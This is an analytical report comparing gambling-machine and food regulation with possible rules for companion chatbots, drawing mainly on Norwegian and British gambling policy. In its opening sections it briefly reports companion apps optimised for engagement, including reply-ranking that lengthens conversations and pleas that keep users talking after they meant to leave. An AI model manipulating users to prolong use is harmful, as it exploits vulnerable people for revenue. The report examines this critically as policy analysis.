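# What the regulation of gambling machines and engineered foods teaches about the design of AI companions

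## What gambling machines, engineered foods and companion chatbots have in common

A gambling machine is an electronic device or online game, such as a slot machine or a betting terminal, that takes repeated rapid bets. An engineered food is an industrial food or drink whose maker has adjusted its sugar, fat, salt and texture so that people consume more of it. A companion chatbot is an AI system that keeps up a human-like relationship with its user. People use these products for different reasons, but the sellers of all three generally earn more when customers use the product more, and a small group of customers uses it far more than everyone else.

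For decades, governments have tried to restrain machine gambling and unhealthy food by banning machines, capping bets, taxing sugary drinks, requiring warning labels and outlawing ingredients. Researchers have evaluated many of these measures. Laws on companion chatbots are new and have almost no track record, so the older cases are the closest available evidence on what happens when a state tries to make a profitable product less absorbing. How well that evidence applies to chatbots depends on how similar the products are.

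### How the companies earn, and from whom

Unlike a general assistant, whose session closes after it answers a question, a companion chatbot keeps the same character and remembers what the user told it after a conversation ends (Rijo, *Explaining companion chatbot*, 2026). Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.ai and Chai offer a range of characters. The apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer engagement (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023 (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026).

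The link between use and revenue is tightest in gambling, where every bet carries an expected profit for the operator. It is looser for chatbots. One more spin costs the owner of a slot machine almost nothing, but every chatbot reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks all night may lose the company money. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. PYMNTS reports that it had spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August, or about $7 million a month, against monthly revenue of a little over $5.3 million. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Longer use brings in more revenue for an app that sells advertising, while one that sells subscriptions mainly needs customers not to cancel. A legal limit on minutes might therefore cost a subscription business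 less than a limit on bets costs a bookmaker.

Companies also tune these products by watching what users do. Staff at Chai describe this process in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They used records of user behaviour to train a scoring model, then had the chatbot discard candidate replies that scored low. When they compared versions on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations ran up to 70% longer and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. The public evidence for food is thinner and less direct than Chai's account of its own experiment. In *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), who are critics of the food industry, argue that manufacturers took "dose optimization" from the tobacco industry, along with ways of delivering rewarding ingredients faster.

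The best figures on heavy users come from gambling accounts. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) covers a year of transactions from some 140,000 British online accounts at seven operators. The top 1% of accounts supplied 37.4% of revenue and the top 10% supplied 79%. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) covers a random sample of about 40,000 customers of the state-owned company that runs most legal gambling in Norway. The top 5% bore 39.5% of all losses. The top 5%'s share varied widely by game, and was 28.3% for the main weekly lottery and 74.3% for an online bingo game. It was only about a quarter on two fast terminal games, both of which had tight legal loss limits. On one of them, Multix, the most anyone in the sample lost in 2019 was 32,400 kroner, exactly twelve times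 the game's monthly limit of 2,700.

Consumption concentrated among a few heavy users doesn't by itself prove compulsion. Rossow and colleagues note that soft-drink consumption is skewed too, though they think a product's addictiveness adds to the skew. The evidence on chatbots covers time spent and topics discussed, not money. Participants in a randomized trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), averaged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, with most near the bottom. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found regular emotional conversation mainly in the top tenth of roughly 6,000 heavy users. Both studies concern a general assistant. Companion apps may have a longer or shorter tail of heavy users, and only the companies have the records that would show which.

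### The parts of a gambling machine

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design*. She found that many heavy users of gambling machines wanted the "machine zone", a trance-like state in which daily worries drop away, rather than a jackpot. Some played for 24 or even 48 hours straight. Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) lists the four features that Schüll holds responsible: solitude, which removes the social cues for stopping; bottomlessness, which means play has no natural end; speed; and teasing, in which the player keeps almost getting what they want. Schüll now finds the same four in social media and video apps. The list is an interpretation based on interviews and industry documents, so regulators cannot use it to determine how much each feature contributes.

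Regulators usually work with narrower quantities. The stake is the money bet in one play. The speed of play is the time from one bet to the next. The return to player is the share of all stakes that the machine pays back as prizes over the long run. Together they fix how quickly an average player loses:

expected loss per hour = stake × plays per hour × (1 − return to player)

Britain's betting-shop terminals once accepted bets of up to £100 every 20 seconds (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, *Betting machine stakes cut to £2*, 2018). At an assumed return of 97%, roughly that of roulette, a player making 180 maximum bets an hour would stake £18,000 and lose £540 on average. Cutting the maximum stake to £2 reduces that expected loss to £10.80. But a stake limit alone doesn't restrict how fast people can bet or what share of stakes the machine returns. A slot game with the same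 £2 stake, a bet every three seconds and an assumed return of 90% has an expected loss of £240 an hour.

Other features affect what the player perceives. A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a winning one, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. In basketball, a near miss gives the shooter useful information, but on a slot machine a random number generator picks each result. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* stresses that a near miss predicts the next spin no better than any other loss. Manufacturers can make near misses more common than chance would by weighting the reels so that symbols next to the jackpot come up often.

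*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies of these two features. In ten of eleven studies that measured skin conductance, near misses produced large responses, a sign of arousal, and nine studies linked them to a stronger wish to play or to longer play. Players still often found near misses unpleasant, and in two studies they could not tell apart machines with different near-miss rates. In a loss disguised as a win, a player might bet 75 credits across 15 lines, get 30 back, and hear the sounds of a real win despite losing 45 credits. Players who meet many of these tend to overestimate how much they are winning. Most of the near-miss experiments used simulated machines, so they are better evidence about arousal and perception than about money lost in a casino.

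### The parts of an engineered food

Food has counterparts to these features, and the clearest evidence comes from a feeding trial at the US National Institutes of Health. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports on ten men and ten women who lived in a hospital ward for 28 days. Each ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are defined by how manufacturers make them and what they add, though scientists dispute the category's boundaries. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, served about twice what anyone needed, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked.

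On the ultra-processed diet, people ate 508 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kg. On the unprocessed diet, they lost 0.9 kg. They rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which doesn't fit well with the popular idea that ultra-processed food is simply too tasty to resist. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute. The diets were also imperfectly matched, since the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram, excluding drinks. The difference in calories eaten shrank a little with time, to 459 a day in the second week of each diet. A four-week study of twenty people can show that a diet causes overeating in a ward, but not what the diet does over years at home.

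A follow-up trial is designed to separate the causes of overeating. Hall described it in an interview with Bonnie Liebman when half the participants had finished. It compares the effects of calorie density with those of "hyperpalatable" foods, meaning those high in fat and sugar, in fat and salt, or in carbohydrate and salt. At that point, participants had eaten about 1,000 calories a day more on an ultra-processed diet high in both than on a minimally processed one. They did not overeat on an ultra-processed diet low in both, despite its dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. If the final results agree, the harm comes from particular adjustable properties rather than from industrial processing itself. Food would then be much like the slot machine, where a change of speed or stake can matter more than the name of the game.

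### Six kinds of rule

Nearly all the measures governments have tried on these products fall into six kinds. The chatbot column gives the nearest equivalent, whether or not any country has adopted it.

| Kind of rule | Gambling machines | Food and drink | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ban the machines | Ban an ingredient | Bar minors from the product |
| Cap | Maximum stake or monthly loss | Maximum salt content | Maximum minutes a day |
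| Tax | Levy on machine revenue | Tax that rises with sugar content | Levy on revenue or on time used |
| Design rule | Minimum time between bets | Smaller maximum package size | No pleas to stay when a user says goodbye |
| User-set limit | Deposit limit chosen by the player | Rare | Time budget chosen by the user |
| Disclosure rule | Odds on display | Warning label | Notice that the user is talking to an AI |

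These categories overlap in practice. A minimum time between bets changes how a machine behaves, but by the formula above it also caps hourly losses. Forrest and McHale describe a Belgian limit of €200 a week on gambling deposits that applied to each website separately and let players ask for an exemption, which brings it close to a limit the player chooses. Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near misses, which Barton and colleagues judge justified, is purely a design rule because it doesn't change stake, speed or price. It is more useful to distinguish measures by whether the user has to act. Caps and design rules take effect without any decision by the user, while warning labels and voluntary limits do nothing until the user responds to them, which a person deep in the machine zone is poorly placed to do.

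### How to tell whether a rule worked

The simplest evaluation compares use before a rule with use after it, which is misleading whenever use was already changing. Suppose machine losses had been falling by 5% a year and then fell by 8% in the year after a new limit. An evaluator who compared only before and after would attribute all eight points to the limit, when three is closer to the truth. The evaluator needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

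An interrupted time series builds one from many measurements on either side of the change, for example monthly losses over several years. The analyst fits a line of this form:

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Y is losses in month t, T is the month the rule began, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The part a + b·t extends the old trend and is the counterfactual. The immediate jump is c, and the change in slope is d. Both also include the effects of anything else that happened around month T, such as a recession or a rival product. A comparison region without the rule helps separate these effects, if one exists.

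Harm is harder to count. Gambling researchers often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions about the past year, such as whether the respondent bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling. Few people score that high. If 0.5% of adults do, a survey of 5,000 contains about 25 of them, too few to detect even a large fall in problem gambling with confidence. Answers about money are even less reliable. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 514 customers of an Australian betting site in which only 4.1% could say, to within 10%, how much they had won or lost over the previous 30 days.

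Use can fall without harm falling, because the people who cut back may not be the ones being harmed. Between 2005 and 2015, inflation-adjusted machine losses per adult in Australia's Northern Territory fell by 22%, but *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses* estimates that losses per problem gambler rose by 34%. Heavy spenders and problem gamblers are also often different people. *Gambling consumption and harm* summarizes a Finnish survey in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. Only 29% of that group had a gambling problem, and more than half of the problem gamblers were outside it, so a rule aimed at the biggest accounts would have missed them.

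### The dispute over the word "addiction"

The main American psychiatric diagnostic manual has classified gambling disorder as an addiction since 2013, but it lists no addiction to food or chatbots. Gearhardt and colleagues still want policymakers to treat ultra-processed foods as addictive products, arguing that manufacturers engineered them to drive compulsive consumption. But everyone has to eat, and Hall's volunteers overate ultra-processed food that they liked no better than the alternative. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* examines eating rate and calorie density as possible explanations, and a person can eat soft, calorie-dense food too quickly without craving it. De Freitas and colleagues likewise acknowledge that companion apps may not rely on "traditional mechanisms of addiction", though they show that the apps can keep people talking after they meant to leave. Some heavy users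 may be getting real comfort from the conversation.

The comparison doesn't depend on whether heavy users of these products have a disorder. A £2 maximum stake lowers what any player can lose on a spin, and a drink made with less sugar contains less for everyone who drinks it. Whether someone has a disorder matters more when deciding how far a government may override an adult's choices, because someone who cannot stop has a stronger claim to protection than someone who would merely prefer to. It therefore affects which rules are fair to impose but has little bearing on whether they work.

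Evaluating any rule requires answering three questions. The first is whether people used the product less than they would have without the rule. The second is whether harm fell among the people who were suffering it. The third is how companies and users responded, including whether the maker changed the recipe or software to get under the threshold, and whether customers stopped using the product or switched to something else.

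## Norway removes slot machines, then brings back a limited kind

Norway removed its slot machines, the bluntest measure in the table above. In 2001 the country had about 19,000 of them, which more than 100 private companies ran in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. Treatment services were reporting more gambling patients, and the government decided to give Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling company, a monopoly on gambling machines. The private operators went to court, and the dispute went through all three levels of the Norwegian courts and the court of the European Free Trade Association (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021, *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*). During the dispute, the government limited the machines to coins by banning banknote slots from 1 July 2006. The state won, and the machines were removed at the end of June 2007.

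Norway then had no legal slot machines for a year and a half, as the public health researcher Ingeborg Rossow recalls in Wikström's *Increased accessibility leads to greater harm* (2017). Bingo halls, however, kept similar machines until 2010. From 2009 Norsk Tipping rolled out a replacement terminal called Multix, with about a fifth as many machines as before. Customers need a personal card to play. A central server enforces a maximum loss per day and per month, and winnings go to the player's account instead of coming out as cash. The company also toned down the lights and sounds.

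The table shows how much Norwegians staked with legal operators, in billions of kroner. The figures come from *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022* (Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues, 2023), a national survey report from the University of Bergen. Stakes include winnings that players bet again, so they are much larger than losses. The figures leave out foreign websites and are not adjusted for inflation.

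| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private slot machines | 27.7 | 23.2 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multix terminals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Commercially run bingo | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Norsk Tipping's online casino, scratch and bingo games | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| All legal gambling | 42.4 | 38.2 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 30.9 | 56.7 |

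### The coin rule

Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, surveyed about 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 each year from 2004 to 2006. Gambling did not change significantly between the first two surveys, so the researchers had a stable baseline. After the coin rule, pupils played slot machines 20% less often, the share who played frequently fell by 26%, and the share with signs of problem gambling fell by 20%.

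Stakes fell by a similar amount. In the first half of 2007, the machines' last six months, players staked 10.4 billion kroner, a quarter less than the six-month average for 2005. Some owners may have taken machines out early, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is large for a rule that didn't change the games and only made it more tedious to put money in.

The evidence for a fall in problem gambling is weaker than the evidence for a fall in play. Hansen's thesis *Game over?* adds school surveys from 2002 and 2008. Overall gambling among pupils fell after the coin rule and the ban, but problem gambling showed no consistent decline. Hansen concludes that other changes in the gambling market may explain part of the survey results.

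### The ban

*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) reports on 1,293 adult machine players surveyed twice in 2007, before and after the ban. After the ban they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems, and even the most active players cut back. There was no sign that they had moved to illegal machines, and they gambled less on other games too, which suggests that one kind of gambling had encouraged another. But the second survey took place within six months of the ban, so it would have missed anyone who switched to something else later. The study also had no comparison group, and any sample of gamblers will include some who were about to cut down anyway.

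Surveys of the general population by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF were less encouraging. *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban* reports no significant change in problem gambling between the surveys before and after the ban. Pallesen and colleagues give the share of respondents with a gambling problem as 0.7% in 2007 and 0.8% in 2008. SINTEF invited 10,000 people each time and about 35% replied, so these percentages represent roughly 25 to 30 people per survey, few enough that the surveys could have missed a substantial fall.

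SINTEF followed up with its respondents in 2009. About half of the slot players it interviewed had cut down sharply or stopped gambling, while the rest gambled as much as before or more. SINTEF interviewed only 48 gamblers, by telephone, and 29 of them said they had a gambling problem, so "half" is a rough estimate at best. In the larger questionnaire study, more people had become less troubled by gambling than had become more troubled.

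Engebø and colleagues have the longest series, with 28,251 telephone interviews from 2005 through 2018. They estimate that an average of 18.7% of people played slot machines each year up to 2007, and that 1.5% played slot machines or Multix each year from 2008 to 2013. Gambling of any kind fell from 82.1% to 76.3%. Play in bingo halls rose from 1.7% to 2.3%, and play on foreign websites rose from 3.6% to 4.2%. Even if all of these extra players had played slots before, they would account for only about one in fourteen of the people who stopped playing machines.

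The series has weaknesses. Only about one in ten of the people the interviewers tried to reach in June 2010 took part. The series has no comparison country, and gambling was also becoming less common in Sweden and Denmark, although Norway's decline was steepest in the years of the coin rule and the ban. Engebø works for the regulator.

The number of players doesn't show how much each one spends. Stakes at commercially run bingo tripled between 2005 and 2009, from 1.7 to 5.1 billion kroner, while the share of people playing in bingo halls barely changed. The increase equals about an eighth of what the slot machines had taken in. Engebø and colleagues suggest that bingo halls gained players because they still had machines much like the old ones. So some spending probably did move from slot machines to other gambling, which the 2007 panel missed, and part of it went to the most similar product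 that was still legal.

The clearest sign that harm fell is the drop in calls about gambling to the national gambling helpline, from 2,077 in 2005 to 912 in 2007 and 657 in 2008. The annual figure stayed below 800 through 2022. Call numbers depend on publicity, and most people with gambling problems never seek help. But Rossow reports that after the coin rule, calls fell most among people whose main problem was slot machines, as one would expect if the rule caused the drop.

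### Why patients at one clinic were worse off

*After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) seems to contradict all this. It covers 99 patients who entered gambling treatment at the Bergen Clinics Foundation between October 2006 and October 2009. Patients who came after the ban were younger and better educated than those who came before it, and more of them had jobs and spouses. They mostly gambled online or on a sports betting game called Odds. They also had more severe problems, with heavier drinking and more suicidal thoughts and attempts.

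Both findings can be true, because removing the machines changes who comes for treatment. Suppose a clinic treats 80 slot players and 20 online gamblers, and the online gamblers have bigger debts. If a ban means that 60 of the slot players no longer need treatment, online gamblers make up half of the 40 patients who remain. The average debt per patient goes up, even though nobody's debt has grown.

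That may not be the whole explanation, because some former slot players may well have gone online and got into deeper trouble there. The half of SINTEF's interviewees who did not cut down are the most likely to have done so. Online gambling was growing anyway, and Rossow says it is difficult to tell whether removing the machines made it grow more in Norway. The clinic study can't show whether this happened because it compares different patients before and after the ban. Only a study that followed the same heavy players for several years could show how many of them moved online.

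### One operator, one account

A monthly loss limit would have been nearly useless on the old machines, because a player could put cash into one company's machine and then move to another's. With a single operator and a personal account, one limit covers a customer's losses on all the terminals. Belgium's deposit limit, by contrast, applied separately to each website.

Norsk Tipping later limited losses on its other games too. Since October 2016 players have been able to lose at most 20,000 kroner a month across all its games. It launched online casino games in 2014 to draw players away from foreign sites, with a separate limit of 10,000 kroner a month. It cut the casino limit to 7,500 in December 2020 and to 5,000 in September 2021.

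A private company that did this would risk losing its best customers to a rival. Norsk Tipping has no legal rival in casino games, and its owner, the state, can tell it to accept less revenue. The company also records how each customer plays. Lotteritilsynet, the regulator, reports in its latest review, *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), that the company rates customers red, yellow or green by risk and sets lower limits for young players. It has also made some high-risk players review their own spending before they could play again.

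Each company's loss limit covers only its own games. Norsk Rikstoto, which has the monopoly on horse betting, has a separate maximum of 20,000 kroner a month, so a customer who reaches the limit at one company can carry on at the other. Rikstoto also lets customers add the past year's winnings to their loss limits, and 97% of its high-risk customers have switched this on. Between December 2022 and September 2025, a software fault let 806 Rikstoto customers play past their limits. For four months in 2024, another fault prevented people using Norsk Tipping's app on an iPhone or iPad from barring themselves from gambling. Lotteritilsynet fined Rikstoto 6 million kroner and Norsk Tipping 36 million.

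A state monopoly also has conflicting incentives. Gambling profits pay for sport and culture, and the legal games have to be attractive enough to compete with foreign ones. Norsk Tipping's online casino had about 400,000 players in 2025, twice as many as five years earlier, and Lotteritilsynet doubts that the company is doing enough to restrain play. Norway has rebuilt much of its machine gambling online, though with limits. In 2022 Norwegians staked almost as many kroner on the state's online games as they had on private slot machines in 2005, although that total overstates what players lose because the casino games pay back a large share of stakes.

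### From 55,000 problem gamblers to 23,000

Problem gambling rose before it fell. The University of Bergen's 2019 survey put the number of problem gamblers at about 55,000. SBC News' *Norway's monopoly brought into question as problem gambling rates increase* (2020) quotes a European betting industry association that took the figure as proof that the monopoly was failing. Pallesen and colleagues' 2022 survey put the number at 23,000. Henrik Nordal of the regulator then said there was "no doubt" that the work against illegal companies was having an effect, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says*.

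Both sides drew strong conclusions from small numbers of respondents. The 2019 estimate rests on 126 respondents and the 2022 estimate on 42, with a margin of error from 16,000 to 30,000 people. The response rate also fell, from 32.7% to 26.0%. The drop in problem gambling is too large to be sampling error alone, but it looks less dramatic over a longer period, since problem gamblers made up 0.6% of the population in 2013, 0.9% in 2015, 1.4% in 2019 and 0.6% again in 2022.

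Pallesen and colleagues offer several explanations. Norsk Tipping had halved its online casino loss limit. Banks had become stricter about blocking payments to foreign gambling companies, and a ban on those companies' television advertising took effect in 2021. A national debt register, which opened in June 2019, made it harder for people in trouble to keep borrowing. The pandemic may also have changed habits. The survey offers some support for the idea that the measures against foreign companies helped, since fewer people were using most kinds of foreign gambling site and respondents had seen less advertising, especially from foreign operators. It can't show how much the loss limit contributed, because all these changes came within about three years and affected the whole country at once.

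Other indicators suggest that problem gambling rose. Between 2019 and 2022, total stakes with legal operators increased from 49.6 to 56.7 billion kroner, and calls to the helpline increased from 621 to 735. Enquiries to a self-help organization also increased, from 436 to 761, but Pallesen and colleagues attribute this to better publicity and longer opening hours. They still conclude that problem gambling fell, because their survey drew a random sample of the population, while the call figures cover only people who seek help. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the fall remains uncertain.

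No newer survey of adults exists. The Norwegian government promises one in its action plan on gambling problems, *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029*, which also cites later Norsk Tipping figures showing some increase in problem gambling, especially among young men. In a 2025 University of Bergen survey, 7.1% of some 9,000 respondents aged 12 to 17 met the criteria for gambling problems, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Video games*. Most of the protections described here don't reach children this age, because nobody under 18 can open a legal account.

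The helpline's figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how the limited games compare with unlimited ones. First-time calls about gambling rose by 44%, to 562, and online casinos were the main problem in 422 of them. Of those, 273 concerned only foreign sites and 15 only Norsk Tipping, although the company estimates that it has 65% of the online casino market. Only two of the 562 calls were mainly about Multix. The limits probably explain some of this gap, but people who want to keep gambling after losing 5,000 kroner in a month have to use foreign sites, and 110 of the casino callers named both Norsk Tipping and foreign sites. Researchers would need to link gambling accounts to medical records to find out how the limits affect players, and the government's plan includes a study of whether the law allows this.

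## Britain limits stakes and the design of slot games

Britain let competing private companies keep running its gambling machines but restricted the bets and the games. The most controversial machine was the fixed-odds betting terminal, a cabinet in betting shops on which customers mostly played simulated roulette. The wheel has 37 numbers but pays out as if it had 36, so the bookmaker keeps an average of 1/37, or 2.7%, of the money staked, a share known as the house edge. With that edge, the hourly-loss formula gives an average loss of £486 an hour for a player who bet the old maximum of £100 every 20 seconds. At the same pace, the average loss is £9.72 an hour under the £2 limit in force since April 2019.

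Real players were slower. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which sets gambling policy, put the average at about 37 seconds a spin in its *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015*. At that pace, £100 bets cost about £260 an hour. The legal maximum is still useful for comparing rules because it shows how much the most reckless player could lose under each one. The table's edges for slot games are assumptions, since games differ.

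| Game | Maximum stake | Most plays per hour | House edge | Expected hourly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 180 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Terminal roulette since April 2019 | £2 | 180 | 2.7% | £9.72 |
| Slot game on the same terminal | £2 | 1,440 | 10% (assumed) | £288 |
| Online slot game since 2025, age 25 and over | £5 | 1,440 | 5% (assumed) | £360 |
| Online slot game since 2025, age 18 to 24 | £2 | 1,440 | 5% (assumed) | £144 |

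The terminals had offered slot games all along. Their stakes were small, but they allowed a spin every 2.5 seconds and kept a larger share of each pound staked than roulette did. Once the maximum roulette stake was cut to £2, they became by far the most expensive games in a betting shop. Online slot games had no legal stake limit until 2025.

### The £50 rule

Betting terminals spread after 2001, when a change in gambling taxes made games with a small house edge more attractive to bookmakers. In 2003 the bookmakers agreed with the regulator to limit each shop to four machines and stakes to £100 a spin, and the Gambling Act 2005 made the stake limit law. By 2016 betting shops had almost 35,000 terminals, which earned them more than betting did.

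The government first tried to reduce high stakes without lowering the £100 maximum. From 6 April 2015, anyone betting more than £50 on a spin needed a registered account or authorization from shop staff. Ministers hoped that this small obstacle would make people stop and think, and that account holders would see how much they had spent.

Forrest and McHale (2017), in *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*, examined how players behaved after the rule took effect. The charity GambleAware commissioned the study, and the machine manufacturers supplied weekly totals from February 2014 to October 2016. The researchers removed seasonal swings and fitted trends before and after the rule, an approach similar to the interrupted time series described earlier.

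The number of bets above £50 fell 45% immediately and was down 77% by mid-December 2015. Few people opened accounts to avoid the limit, and from early 2016 account holders placed less than 8% of all stakes. Most high-staking players apparently preferred smaller bets to giving up their anonymity.

But players kept betting as much money as before. By October 2016, weekly stakes on roulette bets above £50 were £153 million lower than just before the rule, but stakes had risen by £147 million on bets between £40 and £50 and by £12 million on bets between £30 and £40. Players seemed to be replacing single £100 bets with two £50 bets. That takes longer, and the average session grew from 9.8 to 10.8 minutes. Some of that growth continued an older trend, but sessions of more than 45 minutes also became significantly more common.

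Whether the rule reduced losses depends on what would have happened without it. Players were losing 85.0 pence a minute just before it began. The figure dropped to 78.7 pence, then climbed back to 84.2 pence by October 2016, only slightly below where it started. Losses per minute had been rising before the rule, and if that trend had continued they would have reached 93.7 pence. Compared with that projection, the rule reduced the rate of loss by 10%. Longer sessions offset most of that reduction, so the average loss per session was only 3% below its projected level.

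A lower stake limit can also push people towards riskier bets. Forrest and McHale imagine a player who finds a spin exciting only if it could pay £200. If the player bets £100 on the even numbers, the probability of losing it is 19/37, or 51%. Under a £50 limit, an even-money bet pays only £100. To have a chance of £200, the player has to split each £50 stake among nine single numbers. The probability of losing both stakes over two spins is then (28/37)², or 57%, though the house edge hasn't changed. The data don't include how people spread their bets. Losses of hundreds of pounds became more frequent after the rule, but they were already becoming more frequent before it, so there is no strong evidence that the rule backfired.

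The study had no comparison region, and because it used totals from anonymous sessions, it could not follow anyone from one visit to the next or observe harm directly. Still, its pessimistic conclusion seems justified. An earlier survey of loyalty-card customers suggested that most people who bet more than £50 a spin were problem gamblers, so the rule affected the right people, but they went on staking about as much as before.

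A much lower limit is harder to get around. A player can replace a £100 bet with two £50 bets in 40 seconds. Replacing it with £2 bets takes 50 spins, or nearly 17 minutes at the fastest legal speed, and typical players took almost twice as long over each spin. Forrest and McHale warned against assuming that a lower limit would fail because the £50 limit had.

### From £100 to £2

The government chose £2 partly to match the limit on other high-street machines, according to its regulatory watchdog, the RPC (2018). The minister told Parliament that sessions of the most worrying kind still occurred at average stakes of £5 to £10 but never at £2 or below, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Gaming Machine (Miscellaneous Amendments and Revocation) Regulations 2018 Debate* (2018). The Centre for Economics and Business Research had estimated that the cut might reduce the costs of gambling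 harm by £430 million to £1.3 billion a year. However, DCMS acknowledged that there was little data on the likely effects, according to SBC News' *RPC DCMS FOBTs policy fits purpose but assumptions cannot be tested* (2019).

The cap took effect in April 2019. The table gives operators' revenue in the following year, from the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020). Revenue means stakes minus prizes, or what players lost. The law puts the high-stake terminal games, mainly roulette, in category B2, and the faster £2 slot games in category B3.

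| | Revenue, April 2019 to March 2020 | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| B2 games | £12 million | −£1.2 billion (−99%) |
| B3 games | £1.5 billion | +£435 million (+40%) |
| All gambling machines | £2.1 billion | −£719 million (−26%) |
| Adult gaming centres | £425 million | +£36 million (+9%) |
| Online betting, bingo and casino games | £5.7 billion | +£426 million (+8%) |

Terminal roulette almost disappeared as a business. The increase on B3 games equalled a little over a third of the fall on B2 games. DCMS's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2023), a later assessment of the case for limiting online stakes, concluded that players did not move to B3 games on a large scale. That seems too generous to the policy. In the data that Forrest and McHale studied, stakes on the terminals' B3 games grew by roughly 10% a year before the £50 rule, and growth stopped in 2016. Even if growth had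 resumed at the old rate, it would explain only about a quarter of the 40% jump in 2019. Most of the rest was probably money that players had previously staked on roulette.

Movement to online gambling is harder to judge. DCMS points out that online revenue was already rising, but Velvet Glove, Iron Fist's *FOBTs* (2022), a blog post by a critic of the cap, reports that online betting revenue grew by £300 million in the first year of the cap after falling the year before, as one would expect if some terminal players went online. Sports results and marketing could also produce a swing of that size. But substitution clearly wasn't complete, because total gambling losses outside lotteries fell by 4.5%, or almost £500 million. The first pandemic lockdown closed betting shops for only the last 11 days of the year, too short a time to explain the fall.

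B2 machines almost disappeared from betting shops within a few years. According to the same blog post, the shops had 33,685 B2 machines and 31 B3 machines in 2017/18, but seven B2 machines and 24,339 B3 machines in 2021/22. Many of the new B3 machines may be old terminals relabelled as B3, since the terminals had always offered both kinds of game.

The people who still play don't seem to lose less per visit. Players lost an average of £9.08 per terminal session in late 2016 and £12.48 in the first three months of 2026, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) for the later figure, though prices in general also rose over the decade. The 2026 figures imply that the number of machine sessions fell by more than half, from 3.9 million a week in 2016 to about 1.7 million. The two datasets may define a session differently, and the newer one covers only the largest bookmakers,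 but the gap is wide. The cap may have worked less by making play cheaper than by making roulette so dull that people stopped playing it.

### Nobody measured the harm

No evaluation of the £2 cap appears to have measured harm. DCMS compared revenue before and after the cap, described the effect on harm as "less clear", and did no further evaluation because the pandemic had disrupted the data. The University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling* credits the cap with "a consequential reduction in gambling-related harm", but its only evidence is a 45% fall in the terminals' revenue.

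Population surveys don't settle whether the cap reduced problem gambling. The Gambling Commission estimated the rate of problem gambling at 0.5% in the years to September 2018 and 2019, 0.6% in 2020, and 0.3% in 2021 and 2022. As Velvet Glove, Iron Fist notes, the last of these surveys found only 11 problem gamblers among 4,018 people, and the timing of the fall doesn't fit the cap very well, so supporters of the cap could not fairly have claimed the fall as a success.

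The evidence that the cap reduced harm is therefore indirect. Heavy losses from terminal roulette became nearly impossible, problem gamblers were common among the people who had staked most, and replacement spending offset only part of the drop. Some people were probably better off as a result. Nobody knows how many, or how many others got into the same trouble by gambling on their phones.

### Shop closures and imitation roulette

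The bookmakers had warned that a £2 cap would put 4,500 shops and 20,000 jobs at risk, citing an unpublished KPMG report they had paid for. A little over a year into the cap, Zarb-Cousin argued in *Bookies' warnings to government exposed as false* that only about 1,000 shops had closed and 4,000 jobs had been lost. Zarb-Cousin campaigned for the cap and works with Gamban, which sells software that blocks gambling sites. The official count of betting shops fell by 639 in the first year, from about 8,320 to 7,681. The Gambling Commission recorded 6,462 in March 2021, and the count had fallen to 6,219 by 2022.

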